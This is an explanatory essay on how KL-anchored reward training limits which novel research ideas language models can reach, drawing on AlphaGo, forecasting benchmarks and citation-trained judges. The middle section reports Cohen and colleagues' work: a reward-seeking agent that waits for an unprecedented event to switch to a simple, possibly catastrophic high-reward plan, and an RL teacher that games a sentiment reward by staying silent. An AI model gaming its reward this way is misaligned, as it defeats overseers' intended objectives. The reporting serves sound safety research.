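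He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, tested a model's ability to predict scientific insights using the settings recommended for that model, with p at 0.95 and k at 20, so at most 20 tokens were available at each step. They also used a temperature of 0.6, which divides every score by 0.6 before the softmax. This turns odds of 100 to 1 into about 2,150 to 1, so even the unusual tokens that remain available are chosen less often.

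These zeros come from the sampler. If the training program calculates the KL penalty from the model's full probabilities, iron still has its 3% in the reference policy, and the exact optimum could still favour it. But a run that samples with the cut in place will produce no proposals with iron at that point, so it can't reward any.

### Adding up the wordings

An idea's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so losing one wording need not eliminate the idea. Each text on its own is extremely improbable, even a proposal that any expert might write. If the tokens of a 300-token proposal have a typical probability of one half, the whole proposal has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. But if 10⁸⁹ texts of about that probability express the same idea, the model proposes the idea about 5% of the time. A text's tiny probability therefore doesn't show that its idea is rare.

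Nobody can list 10⁸⁹ texts, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling proposals and counting how many express the idea. To count them, they need a rule for deciding when two texts express the same idea. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, use a language model to compare each proposal with a published paper. The model gives up to three points each for agreement on the problem, agreement on the method, and specificity. The two texts match if the problem and method scores total at least five and the specificity score is at least two.

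The probability a policy gives to an idea depends on how broadly someone describes the idea. "Use an iron catalyst" covers every proposal that uses iron with a particular solvent at a particular temperature, so it can't be less probable than any of them. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model ever proposes an idea only because one of them describes it in more detail.

Li and colleagues also built a forecasting system that separates the research move from its wording:

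P(text) ≈ Σ P(text | move) × P(move)

A move consists of an existing line of work, an operation such as extending or simplifying it, and a gap to fill. The system predicts the move and then writes it up. Its developers suggest that moves may be easier to predict than complete proposals, but they haven't tested how much predicting the move separately contributes to the system's results.

### One unusual choice or ten

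If a proposal needs one choice that the model makes 1% of the time, and is otherwise routine, 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it needs two such independent choices, it appears on average once in 10,000 samples. If it needs ten, its probability is 10⁻²⁰, and a computer that wrote a billion proposals a second would produce it about once every 3,000 years.

The KL penalty is much less of an obstacle. Each additional choice with 1% probability adds 4.6β to the reward advantage the idea needs to reach even odds. Ten such choices require 46β, which is only 0.046 when β is 0.001. The exact optimal policy would readily propose the idea, but training would never reward it because the idea would never be sampled.

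Real choices are rarely independent, though. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making the first choice, but once it has, each of the other nine has a 50% chance. The probability of the whole proposal is then 0.01 × 0.5⁹, or about one in 51,000. Such a proposal is still rare, but a large training run could sample it.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about combinations. They gave language-model agents a research field's literature up to the end of 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with the field's 2026 papers. For one comparison, they labelled every document by its task and method. The human papers on automated research covered 200 tasks, 268 methods and 2,871 task-method pairings.

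The agents with the widest coverage worked from assigned topics and could read one another's proposals. They used 192 tasks and 220 methods, and missed only a small share of the tasks and methods in the human papers. They also used 3,441 different pairings of a task with a method, more than the human researchers did, but reached only about half of the human pairings, weighted by how often the papers used each one. With 200 tasks and 268 methods there are 53,600 possible pairings, so two groups can easily use the same tasks and methods but combine them differently. The comparison covers one model and one field, and a full research plan requires far more choices than a task and a method.

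### Ideas missing from the experts' record

Suppose a record of 10,000 expert proposals contains none that uses iron. A model that copied the observed frequencies would give iron zero probability. One remedy, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary proposal for each option. With 50 candidate metals, iron then gets 1/10,050. A neural network has no such explicit rule, but softmax keeps its probabilities above zero. Because its parameters are shared, training on ideas in the record also gives some probability to similar ideas outside it. If experts often propose nickel and copper, and the network has learned that iron resembles them, it may give iron more probability than Laplace's rule would.

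Imitation training also tends to leave some probability on things experts never do, because it minimises the forward divergence, KL(expert ‖ model), which stays small if that probability is small.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which experts never propose a certain idea, but both the model that imitates them and the policy trained from that model propose it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the experts to the imitator is about 0.01 nats, and the divergence from the trained policy to the imitator is zero. But the divergence from the trained policy to the experts is infinite. The KL penalty in training measures divergence from the imitator, so it can allow the trained policy to propose ideas that the experts never propose.

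Their main theorem concerns how much probability an ideal Bayesian imitator has left over in unfamiliar situations. The imitator has a universal prior, so it weighs every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person acts. For any hypothesis that has predicted this person well so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, and then predicts completely different behaviour. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.

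The two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything in the record, so the record can't reduce the ratio between their weights. When the unprecedented event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives appreciable weight to the new behaviour, even if the person would never behave that way. A change that takes 20 bits to describe keeps a relative weight of about one in a million, while one that takes 200 bits keeps about one in 10⁶⁰.

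More data helps surprisingly little. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A reward-seeking agent can wait for something new to happen, then switch to a simple plan for getting nearly the highest possible reward. It incurs a KL penalty of roughly Δ bits once, and this bound doesn't depend on how long the new behaviour lasts.

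Cohen and colleagues present this as a danger because such a plan could be catastrophic. The same result is encouraging for someone looking for new ideas, because an open-minded imitator facing a new research problem can't confidently rule out a simple departure from what experts have done before.

The result applies less directly to real models, since no computer can run the ideal imitator. The instruction "Find the best possible experiment and propose it" is very short, but carrying it out could take more computation than any network has. A network is more likely to give probability to departures that are easy both to describe and to carry out.

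### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves like this by using the language model Mixtral to write conversations between a teacher and a student. Ordinary Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward depended on those scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and over that length the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

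With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Many empty exchanges fit into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent only part of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model shows it in one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. Nobody counted, but their guess seems reasonable. If it is right, Mixtral is more likely to behave this way than the people it learned from.

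Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. A model that has just read several silent exchanges gives a high probability to another, so the later silences added almost nothing. If each silence had an independent probability of 1%, 20 of them would contribute 92 nats.

An expert-derived policy may give a simple new research idea much more probability than a complicated one. Running a reaction without a catalyst departs from normal practice once, and the rest of the plan can be standard, whereas using an unusual catalyst, solvent, pressure and light source departs from it four times. Even if experts have never proposed either, a model trained on their work would probably suggest the reaction without a catalyst far more often.

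But a simple idea isn't necessarily a good one. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers, it rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment was also small. It had three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. They note that Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian, and that they didn't test whether the highest-reward behaviours are generally simple.

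One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. Suppose three plausible models of an expert give an idea probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero. A Bayesian imitator that weights them equally would give it the average, 0.37%. The pessimistic imitator would give it the lowest figure, zero. It would do the same for every option and ask a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, anything the expert never does gets zero, and the KL penalty then keeps it at zero.

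Such a reference would make the argument about experts exactly right. Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it.

### Move 37

The best-known case of a machine making a move that was very unlikely under its model of human experts comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game went against centuries of accepted wisdom and helped it win. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's account of the match, gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" but doesn't say where the estimate came from. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a personal web page about the game, attributes it to AlphaGo's network trained on human games.

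In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. They first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted the move played 57% of the time. Its last layer was a softmax over all legal moves, so every legal move got a probability above zero.

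They then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They rewarded it only for winning, with no KL penalty, and the copy came to beat the imitator in more than 80% of games. They used the copy's games to train a value network to predict the winner from a given position.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, it picked the move a with the highest value of

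Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives the move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. The part after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is proportional to P(a) and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most.

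The formula has separate terms for how often a human would play a move and how good the move is. Suppose c is 1, an untried move starts with a Q of zero, and the search has spent nearly all its simulations on a favourite with a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.05. The search first tries a move with a P of 0.01 after about 100 simulations, and a move with a P of 0.0001, like move 37, after about 260,000.

If the move then proves better than the favourite, the search keeps returning to it, and its low prior matters less and less. The search still has to run long enough for the move's visit count to overtake the favourite's. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a commentary on the match, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its low prior.

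If move 37's prior had been zero, it would have received no exploration bonus, however long the search ran. In the example, its total would stay at zero while the favourite's stayed above 0.05, so the search would never try it. The search could still try it if every alternative looked like a loss, because their totals could then fall below zero. The exponential tilt has no such exception, because it multiplies the prior by an exponential function of value, and a prior of zero stays zero. AlphaGo instead adds to the value a bonus that depends on the prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. Move 37 shows that a good estimate of value can overcome a prior of one in 10,000, and the tilt predicts the same when β is small enough.

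Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when P, which guided its search, came from the network trained to imitate human players than when it came from the stronger network trained by self-play. They attributed this to people considering a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

People also make very unlikely moves. According to Google DeepMind, Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win, was another one-in-10,000 choice. If 200 of the available moves each have that probability, a player will choose one of them about once in 50 turns. Novel research ideas could likewise be common as a group even if each is very rare, but most of them would be bad, just as most unlikely Go moves are.

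In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program can do without an expert reference. It started from random play, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

### What Go has and research lacks

When AlphaGo played move 37, there were 36 stones on a board of 361 points, which left about 325 possible moves. A random pick from these would have been about 30 times as likely to be move 37 as a pick from the network trained on human games. A search can try every move on a list that short, including those humans neglect. Research has no such list, so a system for research depends much more on its reference policy to find anything worth testing.

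Feedback is also much faster in Go than in laboratory tests, whose results can be ambiguous. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and Silver and colleagues' program could play out about 1,000 simulated games per second on each processor thread. Its value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that move 37 signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. The claim is most convincing for problems that resemble Go, where a program can generate valid candidates and check them quickly. It is less convincing for choosing a research question, where there is no list of legal moves and no final score.

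### Predicting papers before they appear

Researchers have tried to measure more directly how close models come to ideas that nobody has published yet. In a time-split test, they give a model the literature up to a certain date, ask it to propose ideas, and credit those that resemble later papers. The later papers must not be in the model's training data, which is hard to guarantee.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ideas with papers published in the 30 months from June 2023. When the model could search papers from before that period, 81% of its ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% when it had only a topic. But the model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the later papers.

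Among the ideas based on a literature search, those that another language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this as evidence that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound novel. He acknowledges that the test also favours conventional ideas, because an idea that nobody pursued within 30 months scores zero.

Match rates also depend on what counts as a match. In Jiang's test, nearly every idea had a match when he used a looser similarity threshold. Li and colleagues allowed five forecasts for each topic and date, and checked them against papers from roughly the next four months. At least one of GPT-4.1's five forecasts matched a paper 49% of the time when it worked from recent abstracts, and 76% when it worked from a summary of recent research. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 95% with a summary. But in a separate check, the Qwen2.5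 models' forecasts were broader, so it is unclear how much of this success came from better anticipation.

He-Yueya and colleagues gave models summaries of two earlier papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that combined them. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the later paper's actual insight. A model with four billion parameters averaged 4.75, which usually meant that its answer had the right topic but missed the central contribution. Much larger commercial models did about as well.

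Training the small model to imitate the real insights helped only slightly, but using the similarity score as a reward raised its average to 35% above that of Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model. The model could learn from partly right answers, as with the partial credit for programming puzzles.

This result has two important limits. The researchers used the later paper to choose the two earlier ones, so the model never had to find the pair itself. They also excluded papers published after July 2023 from their own training data, but the original model may already have been trained on some of them. Reward training could then have helped it recall those papers rather than predict them.

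Such leaks are hard to check for. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten papers from after its cutoff and asked what each contained. None recognised any of the papers. But a model can learn an idea without retaining the title, and the paper still lists contamination as a limitation.

Zhong and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to leaks, because two of their six models finished training before 2026. On average, the agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in 2026 papers. The human papers themselves scored only 11% to 14% when the researchers compared them with one another in the same way, so the agents scored about 2%. The two older models did better than the four that might have seen the papers, so leaks are unlikely to explain the matches.

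The agents found the problems that researchers worked on far more often than the methods those researchers used. As the number of proposals increased from 300 to as many as 5,188, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. An idea that doesn't appear in 5,000 proposals could still have a probability of up to about 0.06%, so the missing ideas may be rare rather than impossible.

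The agents also made many proposals that matched nothing in the 2026 literature, and some of these could have been good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, the unmatched proposals averaged 47, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper and 72 for human papers that no agent had anticipated. Nobody ran the experiments, and reviewers, too, may underrate unfamiliar ideas. But the unmatched proposals also scored lowest for feasibility, which suggests that most of them were weaker.

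## What reward-trained generators of research ideas have shown

He-Yueya and colleagues rewarded their model for matching insights that researchers had already published. Three other projects from 2026 reward a model for ideas that nobody has tested, which is closer to the arrangement in the argument about experts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* bases the reward on citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also uses citations, but the model is first trained to imitate published ideas. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single researcher's ratings instead of the research community's citations.

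| System | Starting policy | Reward | β | Judges of the final ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* | General language models | Win rate under a citation-trained judge, from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | Three language models |
| Kale and colleagues | A model trained to imitate published ideas | Predicted citation level, from 0 to 5 | 0.01 | Three language models |
| Gu and colleagues | A general language model | One researcher's predicted rating, minus penalties | 0 | That researcher, who is a person or a language model |

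None of the papers reports how often the starting model would have proposed the ideas that the trained model favours. They show what a learned reward encourages, but they can't show whether training reached ideas that the starting model almost never proposed.

### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* took 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. It kept a pair only if the gap in citations was at least eight and at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. It then trained judge models to pick the more cited paper in each pair.

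To score on a pair, a model had to pick the right paper in both possible orders, so independent random guesses would score 25%. The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7% on the main test of 1,000 pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The commercial model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. The judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are later than any in its training pairs, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference papers had the better reviews.

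Training helps less on unfamiliar material. A smaller, four-billion-parameter judge improved by 22 percentage points on physics after training on every field, but by only 9 after training on computer science alone. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports a gain of 3 points, or five pairs out of 160, on biology preprints, a field and a source that were both absent from the judge's training pairs. This smaller judge scored 77.3% on the main test and supplied the reward for the idea generator.

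### A tournament of eight ideas

The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposes a follow-up. During training it writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. A proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

This design avoids the zero-reward barrier. Twenty-eight wins can't be divided equally among eight proposals, so some always win more than others and the model always has something to learn from. But if all eight proposals are conventional, the model still learns to write more like the winner.

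At a β of 0.001, the KL penalty is almost irrelevant. One extra win adds 1/7 to a proposal's reward, which would multiply its odds at the optimum by about 10⁶² if the competing proposals stayed the same. Sampling is a much tighter limit, because the run generated 32,000 proposals in one pass over 4,000 papers, and top-p sampling with p at 0.9 excluded the least likely tokens.

The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its starting version in 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later papers. A 4-billion-parameter generator won 76.5% and 76.0%. Against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the larger generator's average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

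The same three commercial models also judged all the comparisons. They predicted by majority vote which paper would get more citations, the same criterion the reward model had used in training. No person rated the ideas. The researchers also trained a generator using the small judge before it had been trained on citations. That generator still beat its starting version 73.0% of the time, so a good part of the improvement did not come from citation data.

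The paper does not measure how novel or varied the ideas are, and leaves "distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work. A generator could therefore have achieved these win rates by proposing the same fashionable kind of follow-up to every paper.

### Imitation first, then reward

Kale and colleagues' training method comes closest to the two stages in the argument. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 35,000 of these pairs to write the idea when given the goal. This produced an expert-derived reference policy, which they trained further with rewards and a KL penalty. They don't say which model the penalty used as its reference, but it is normally the model at the start of reward training, which here is the one trained to imitate the papers' ideas.

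The reward comes from a second model that predicts which of five citation levels an idea would reach. The levels range from at most about one citation every three years to 40 or more a year. Each step up adds 1.25 to the reward, which at a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 10⁵⁴.

But every idea in the top level gets the same reward of 5, whether it leads to a solid paper with 40 citations a year or one that founds a new field. If the imitator proposes the solid idea 1,000 times as often as the field-founding one, the exact optimum does too, however small β is.

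The reward model picks the right citation level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Citations may be predictable largely because of the topic. Simple word-frequency models reached 34.5% when they saw only the research goal and 36.2% when they also saw the idea. Reward training compares ideas for the same goal, so a popular topic can't help one idea beat another, and the reward has to rely on differences between the ideas, which are probably the hardest part to predict.

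Three language models judged whether each of the generator's ideas was "impactful" by comparing it with the original paper's idea for the same goal. By majority vote, 30.7% of the ideas passed before any training, 26.6% after imitation and 51.7% after reward training. A plausible explanation for the drop after imitation is that about a fifth of the ideas the model learned from came from papers that almost nobody cited. Starting from an expert-derived policy didn't stop the model from improving by the judges' standard.

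That standard is uncertain, however, because GPT-5.1 passed 19.9% of the final ideas and GPT-4.1 passed 81.8% of the same ones. The judges agreed only that the reward-trained model did best. Kale and colleagues describe its ideas as more concrete and closer to something an engineer could build. In one example, the goal was to stop people from fooling face recognition with photographs or masks. The reward-trained model's proposal included a named architecture, several modules with their own acronyms, and a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested the system. An idea can evidently look more impactful because it reads like a finished paper.

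### One researcher's ratings

Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this. Before scoring an idea, their program has a separate model rewrite it in neutral language. Another model then deducts up to one point for each of five faults, which include misrepresenting earlier work, presenting hoped-for results as established, and repackaging existing ideas.

The rest of the reward predicts how much a particular researcher would like the idea. The five "researchers" were two people with PhD-level training and three language models. Each rated 2,000 ideas that five other language models wrote in response to 400 real requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model and a separate eight-billion-parameter generator for each researcher. They set the KL penalty to zero, so the starting model mattered only in determining where training began and what the generator first sampled.

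The two people then compared their own generator's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older commercial model. One preferred the generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. These are among the few human judgments of such a system, but random choices would favor the generator in at least 36 of 60 cases about 8% of the time. The three language models preferred their own generators in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons each.

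The reward models also show how far people and language models disagree. The one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered pairs of ideas the same way as the first person 54% of the time and the second person 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on either person's ratings matched the other person about 75% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the models trained on language-model ratings were also given a literature review. GPT-5.6 Terra was closer to the two people, at 67% and 62%. Even so, a win rate decided entirely by language models, as in the two citation-based projects, is weak evidence of what scientists would think.

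Terra was also the judge in these papers' closest equivalent to a pass@k test. The starting model wrote eight ideas for each request, and Terra's reward model chose the best. Terra still preferred the trained generator's idea in 60 of 76 cases, so training did more than pick the best of eight ideas that the starting model would have written anyway. It may not have done more than picking the best of 1,000 would, but nobody tested that.

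The comparison was also uneven, because the selection from eight ideas used only the predicted rating and ignored the five faults. When Gu and colleagues trained a generator without deductions for those faults, Terra preferred the full version in 69 of 76 cases.

### When the judge overlooks a good idea

All three systems have a limit separate from the prior. An idea may have reasonable probability under the reference policy and appear in the samples, yet earn no reward because the judge doesn't recognise its value.

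Suppose the generator in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* makes a certain kind of unusual proposal once in 1,000 attempts, or about 32 times in a run of 32,000. If the judge ranks each one last in its group of eight, and the other results are spread evenly, each gets an advantage of −1.53. Training then makes this kind of proposal rarer each time it appears, so a longer run would suppress it further.

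Lowering β also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge scores a good idea 0.1 below its conventional rivals, the optimal policy divides the idea's odds relative to them by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 10⁴³ when β is 0.001. A strong KL penalty limits this loss, but it also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare idea that the judge likes.

A judge trained on citations is likely to make this mistake with ideas that were ahead of their time. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity attracted little notice until 1900, so a judge trained on citations from before then would have learned to rate such papers low. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that some papers become influential only after a slow start, and Kale and colleagues write that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant paradigms.

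The tests of the judge would hardly detect this problem. If one pair in 1,000 contained a neglected masterpiece, a judge could get every such pair wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. For the test on 2025 papers, the researchers counted citations in July 2026, at most 19 months after publication, so an idea had to catch on quickly to count as a success. For the test on conference reviews, they made the labels more reliable by removing the half of the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge handles the most divisive papers.

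This preference can affect which ideas the generator proposes. One seed paper, *The Invisible Leash?* by Wu and colleagues, found that reward training tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Given this paper before its own training, the generator proposed making the starting model's outputs more varied before reward training begins. After its own training, it proposed a bonus during reward training for answers that differ from what the starting model would usually write.

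All three judges preferred the bonus. GLM-5's stated reason was that changes to a reward are easier to adopt than methods that alter the starting model, and so gather citations faster. That may well be right about citations, but the losing idea, a more varied starting model, arguably comes closer to the cause of the problem because it changes which answers the model samples. A bonus can act only on answers that the model already samples. Both abstracts report successful experiments that nobody has run.

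Citations are a defensible way to choose among ordinary proposals if the community is usually right to ignore an odd idea, since a judge needs to be right only on average. This defence doesn't help much with novel research moves, where the judge's average accuracy is least informative.

Replacing the community with one person, as Gu and colleagues do, could help if that person has good and unusual taste. When one language-model researcher compared its own generator with one trained for another researcher, the other researcher's generator won only 3% to 37% of the time, so training does follow individual preferences. But the reward model learns from ratings of ideas that language models wrote, so the researcher never got to rate any kind of idea that those models didn't propose.

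### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reward an idea that only sounds new. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto published *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but slightly less feasible. The model is more than two years old and wasn't trained on the outcomes of research ideas, so the study is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

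Its follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), is more relevant to rewards. The same three researchers recruited 43 experts, each of whom carried out a randomly assigned idea from a person or the model and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers read the papers, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. This erased the model's initial lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

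Any reward based on a written proposal measures how good an idea looks before anyone tests it. None of the three systems carried out its ideas, and both citation-based projects rely on abstracts or short descriptions. A reward based on completed experiments would be more trustworthy, but experiments take a long time. Each of the 43 experts spent over 100 hours testing a single idea. At that rate, testing all 32,000 proposals from the run in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* would take more than three million hours.

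### Open problems in mathematics

Testing whether an idea works takes far fewer resources in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks only whether every step of a proof follows by the rules, so an idea that every mathematician would have ignored still passes if it leads to a valid proof.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. This selection matters because some problems may remain open only because few people have tried them. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working on its own with a budget of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom evaluated five systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

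Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later reported that 17 of the problems had been solved, including some by people. All the solutions are more recent than the published training data of any model it tested. The models therefore can't have learned these proofs in training, which was a serious worry in the tests of predicted papers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. Its example is the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a fixed number of points in a plane.

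These results show that systems trained by imitation and reward can do more than repeat what experts have already done. They are still consistent with the argument from Cromwell's rule, because a proof can be new even if every step in it was fairly likely under the starting model. For example, the model may have combined two familiar methods from distant fields that few mathematicians know equally well. It may also have tried many other approaches first, since each attempt can run for up to 72 hours.

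Another possibility is that the decisive step was extremely rare at first and reward training made it common. The published proof would look the same in each case, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right unless the developer releases the starting model's probabilities and the KL penalty settings. The 66 problems that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve are equally ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the right idea or had it and failed to complete the proof.

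The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to ask new questions, because its problems came from Erdős and other mathematicians. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. For a related collection of open problems, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to judge how significant each result would be. The choice of problems therefore reflects the community's taste, including whatever it overlooks.

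### Measuring how rare an idea was

To settle the matter for a particular discovery, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as its key idea, then find out how often experts, the starting model and the trained model each propose it. Epoch AI links to public transcripts of its own successful attempts, which could help to identify the decisive step.

They would then give the original problem to both models and to experts who hadn't seen the solution, and count how often each produced the idea. The models should sample from their full probabilities, without removing unlikely tokens. If the starting model produced the idea once in 300 attempts, reward training only made the model produce it more reliably. If the starting model never produced it in a million attempts but the trained model produced it in one out of every ten, training raised its probability by a factor of more than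 30,000.

When an idea is too rare to find by sampling the starting model, the trained model can help. Let π be the trained policy and π_ref the starting one. The idea's probability under the starting model is

P_ref(idea) = average over samples y from π of [1 if y contains the idea, otherwise 0] × π_ref(y)/π(y)

Suppose 5% of the trained model's attempts contain the idea, and the starting model is, on average, one ten-thousandth as likely as the trained model to produce those texts. The starting model's estimated chance of producing the idea is then 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 200,000. The method works only if the trained model can still produce every wording of the idea that the starting model might use. It also becomes unreliable for long texts, because small differences at each token multiply into enormous ones, and a few samples can dominate the average. It would therefore be much easier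 to apply to a one-paragraph research proposal than to a proof that emerges from days of work.

Researchers would need the idea's starting probability and the value of β to judge whether the KL penalty could have been an obstacle. They would also need to know how many attempts the model made during training and whether the developers had added solutions written by people or other models, since these could introduce the idea without any help from reward.

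The experiment is already practical for small generators of research ideas, because the starting models in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* are open and the paper gives its training settings. A researcher could sample 10,000 proposals from the starting model for each of a few dozen seed papers. Any idea that the model proposes for a seed paper with a probability of at least 3 in 10,000 would then have at least a 95% chance of appearing in that paper's sample. Comparing the samples with the trained generator's winning proposals would show how many of the winners the starting model could already write.

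## Ways to widen what an anchored system can reach

Reward training can miss a novel idea because the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, because its reward is too small to make up for its rarity, or because the model never samples it. Researchers have several ways to weaken the reference policy's influence, but most address only one or two of these obstacles.

| Remedy | Ends an exact zero | Reduces the reward advantage needed | Makes a first sample likelier |
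|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing a broad distribution into the reference | Yes | From infinite to finite | Barely |
| Resetting the reference to the trained policy | No | Yes | If training rewards related ideas |
| Adding new information to the prompt | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Searching from earlier solutions or outside proposals | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Changing the reward | No | Yes | Rarely |

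### A floor under every candidate

The most direct way to obey Cromwell's rule is to mix the reference with a distribution that covers every candidate:

π_mix(y) = (1 − ε) × π_ref(y) + ε × u(y)

Here u is the broad distribution and ε is its share of the total probability. Suppose a chemist lists 1,000 catalysts, 1,000 solvents, 1,000 additives and 1,000 sets of conditions, which together make 10¹² possible experiments. If developers spread 1% of the probability evenly over them, each experiment gets at least 10⁻¹⁴. Experiments that were already likely under the reference lose only about 1% of their probability.

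No experiment on the list now has a probability of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. The paper presents this as protection against mode collapse, in which a model ends up producing only a few outputs. That protection is weak because a probability can be above zero but negligible.

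An experiment with probability 10⁻¹⁴ under the reference policy needs a reward advantage of about 32β to reach even odds. That is 0.032 when β is 0.001, but 3.2 when β is 0.1, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. Sampling is a much bigger problem. The experiment would appear on average once in 10¹⁴ proposals, and the training run in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* generated 32,000, so it would take about three billion runs of that size to produce the experiment once.

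Developers can do better by setting a minimum probability for each choice instead of each complete experiment. If the model picks its catalyst at random 1% of the time, every catalyst has a probability of at least 10⁻⁵. An otherwise routine experiment with one particular neglected catalyst then appears about once in 100,000 proposals. But this helps only with ideas that depart from normal practice once. If an experiment needs a neglected option for all four choices, its guaranteed probability is 10⁻²⁰, which is lower than before.

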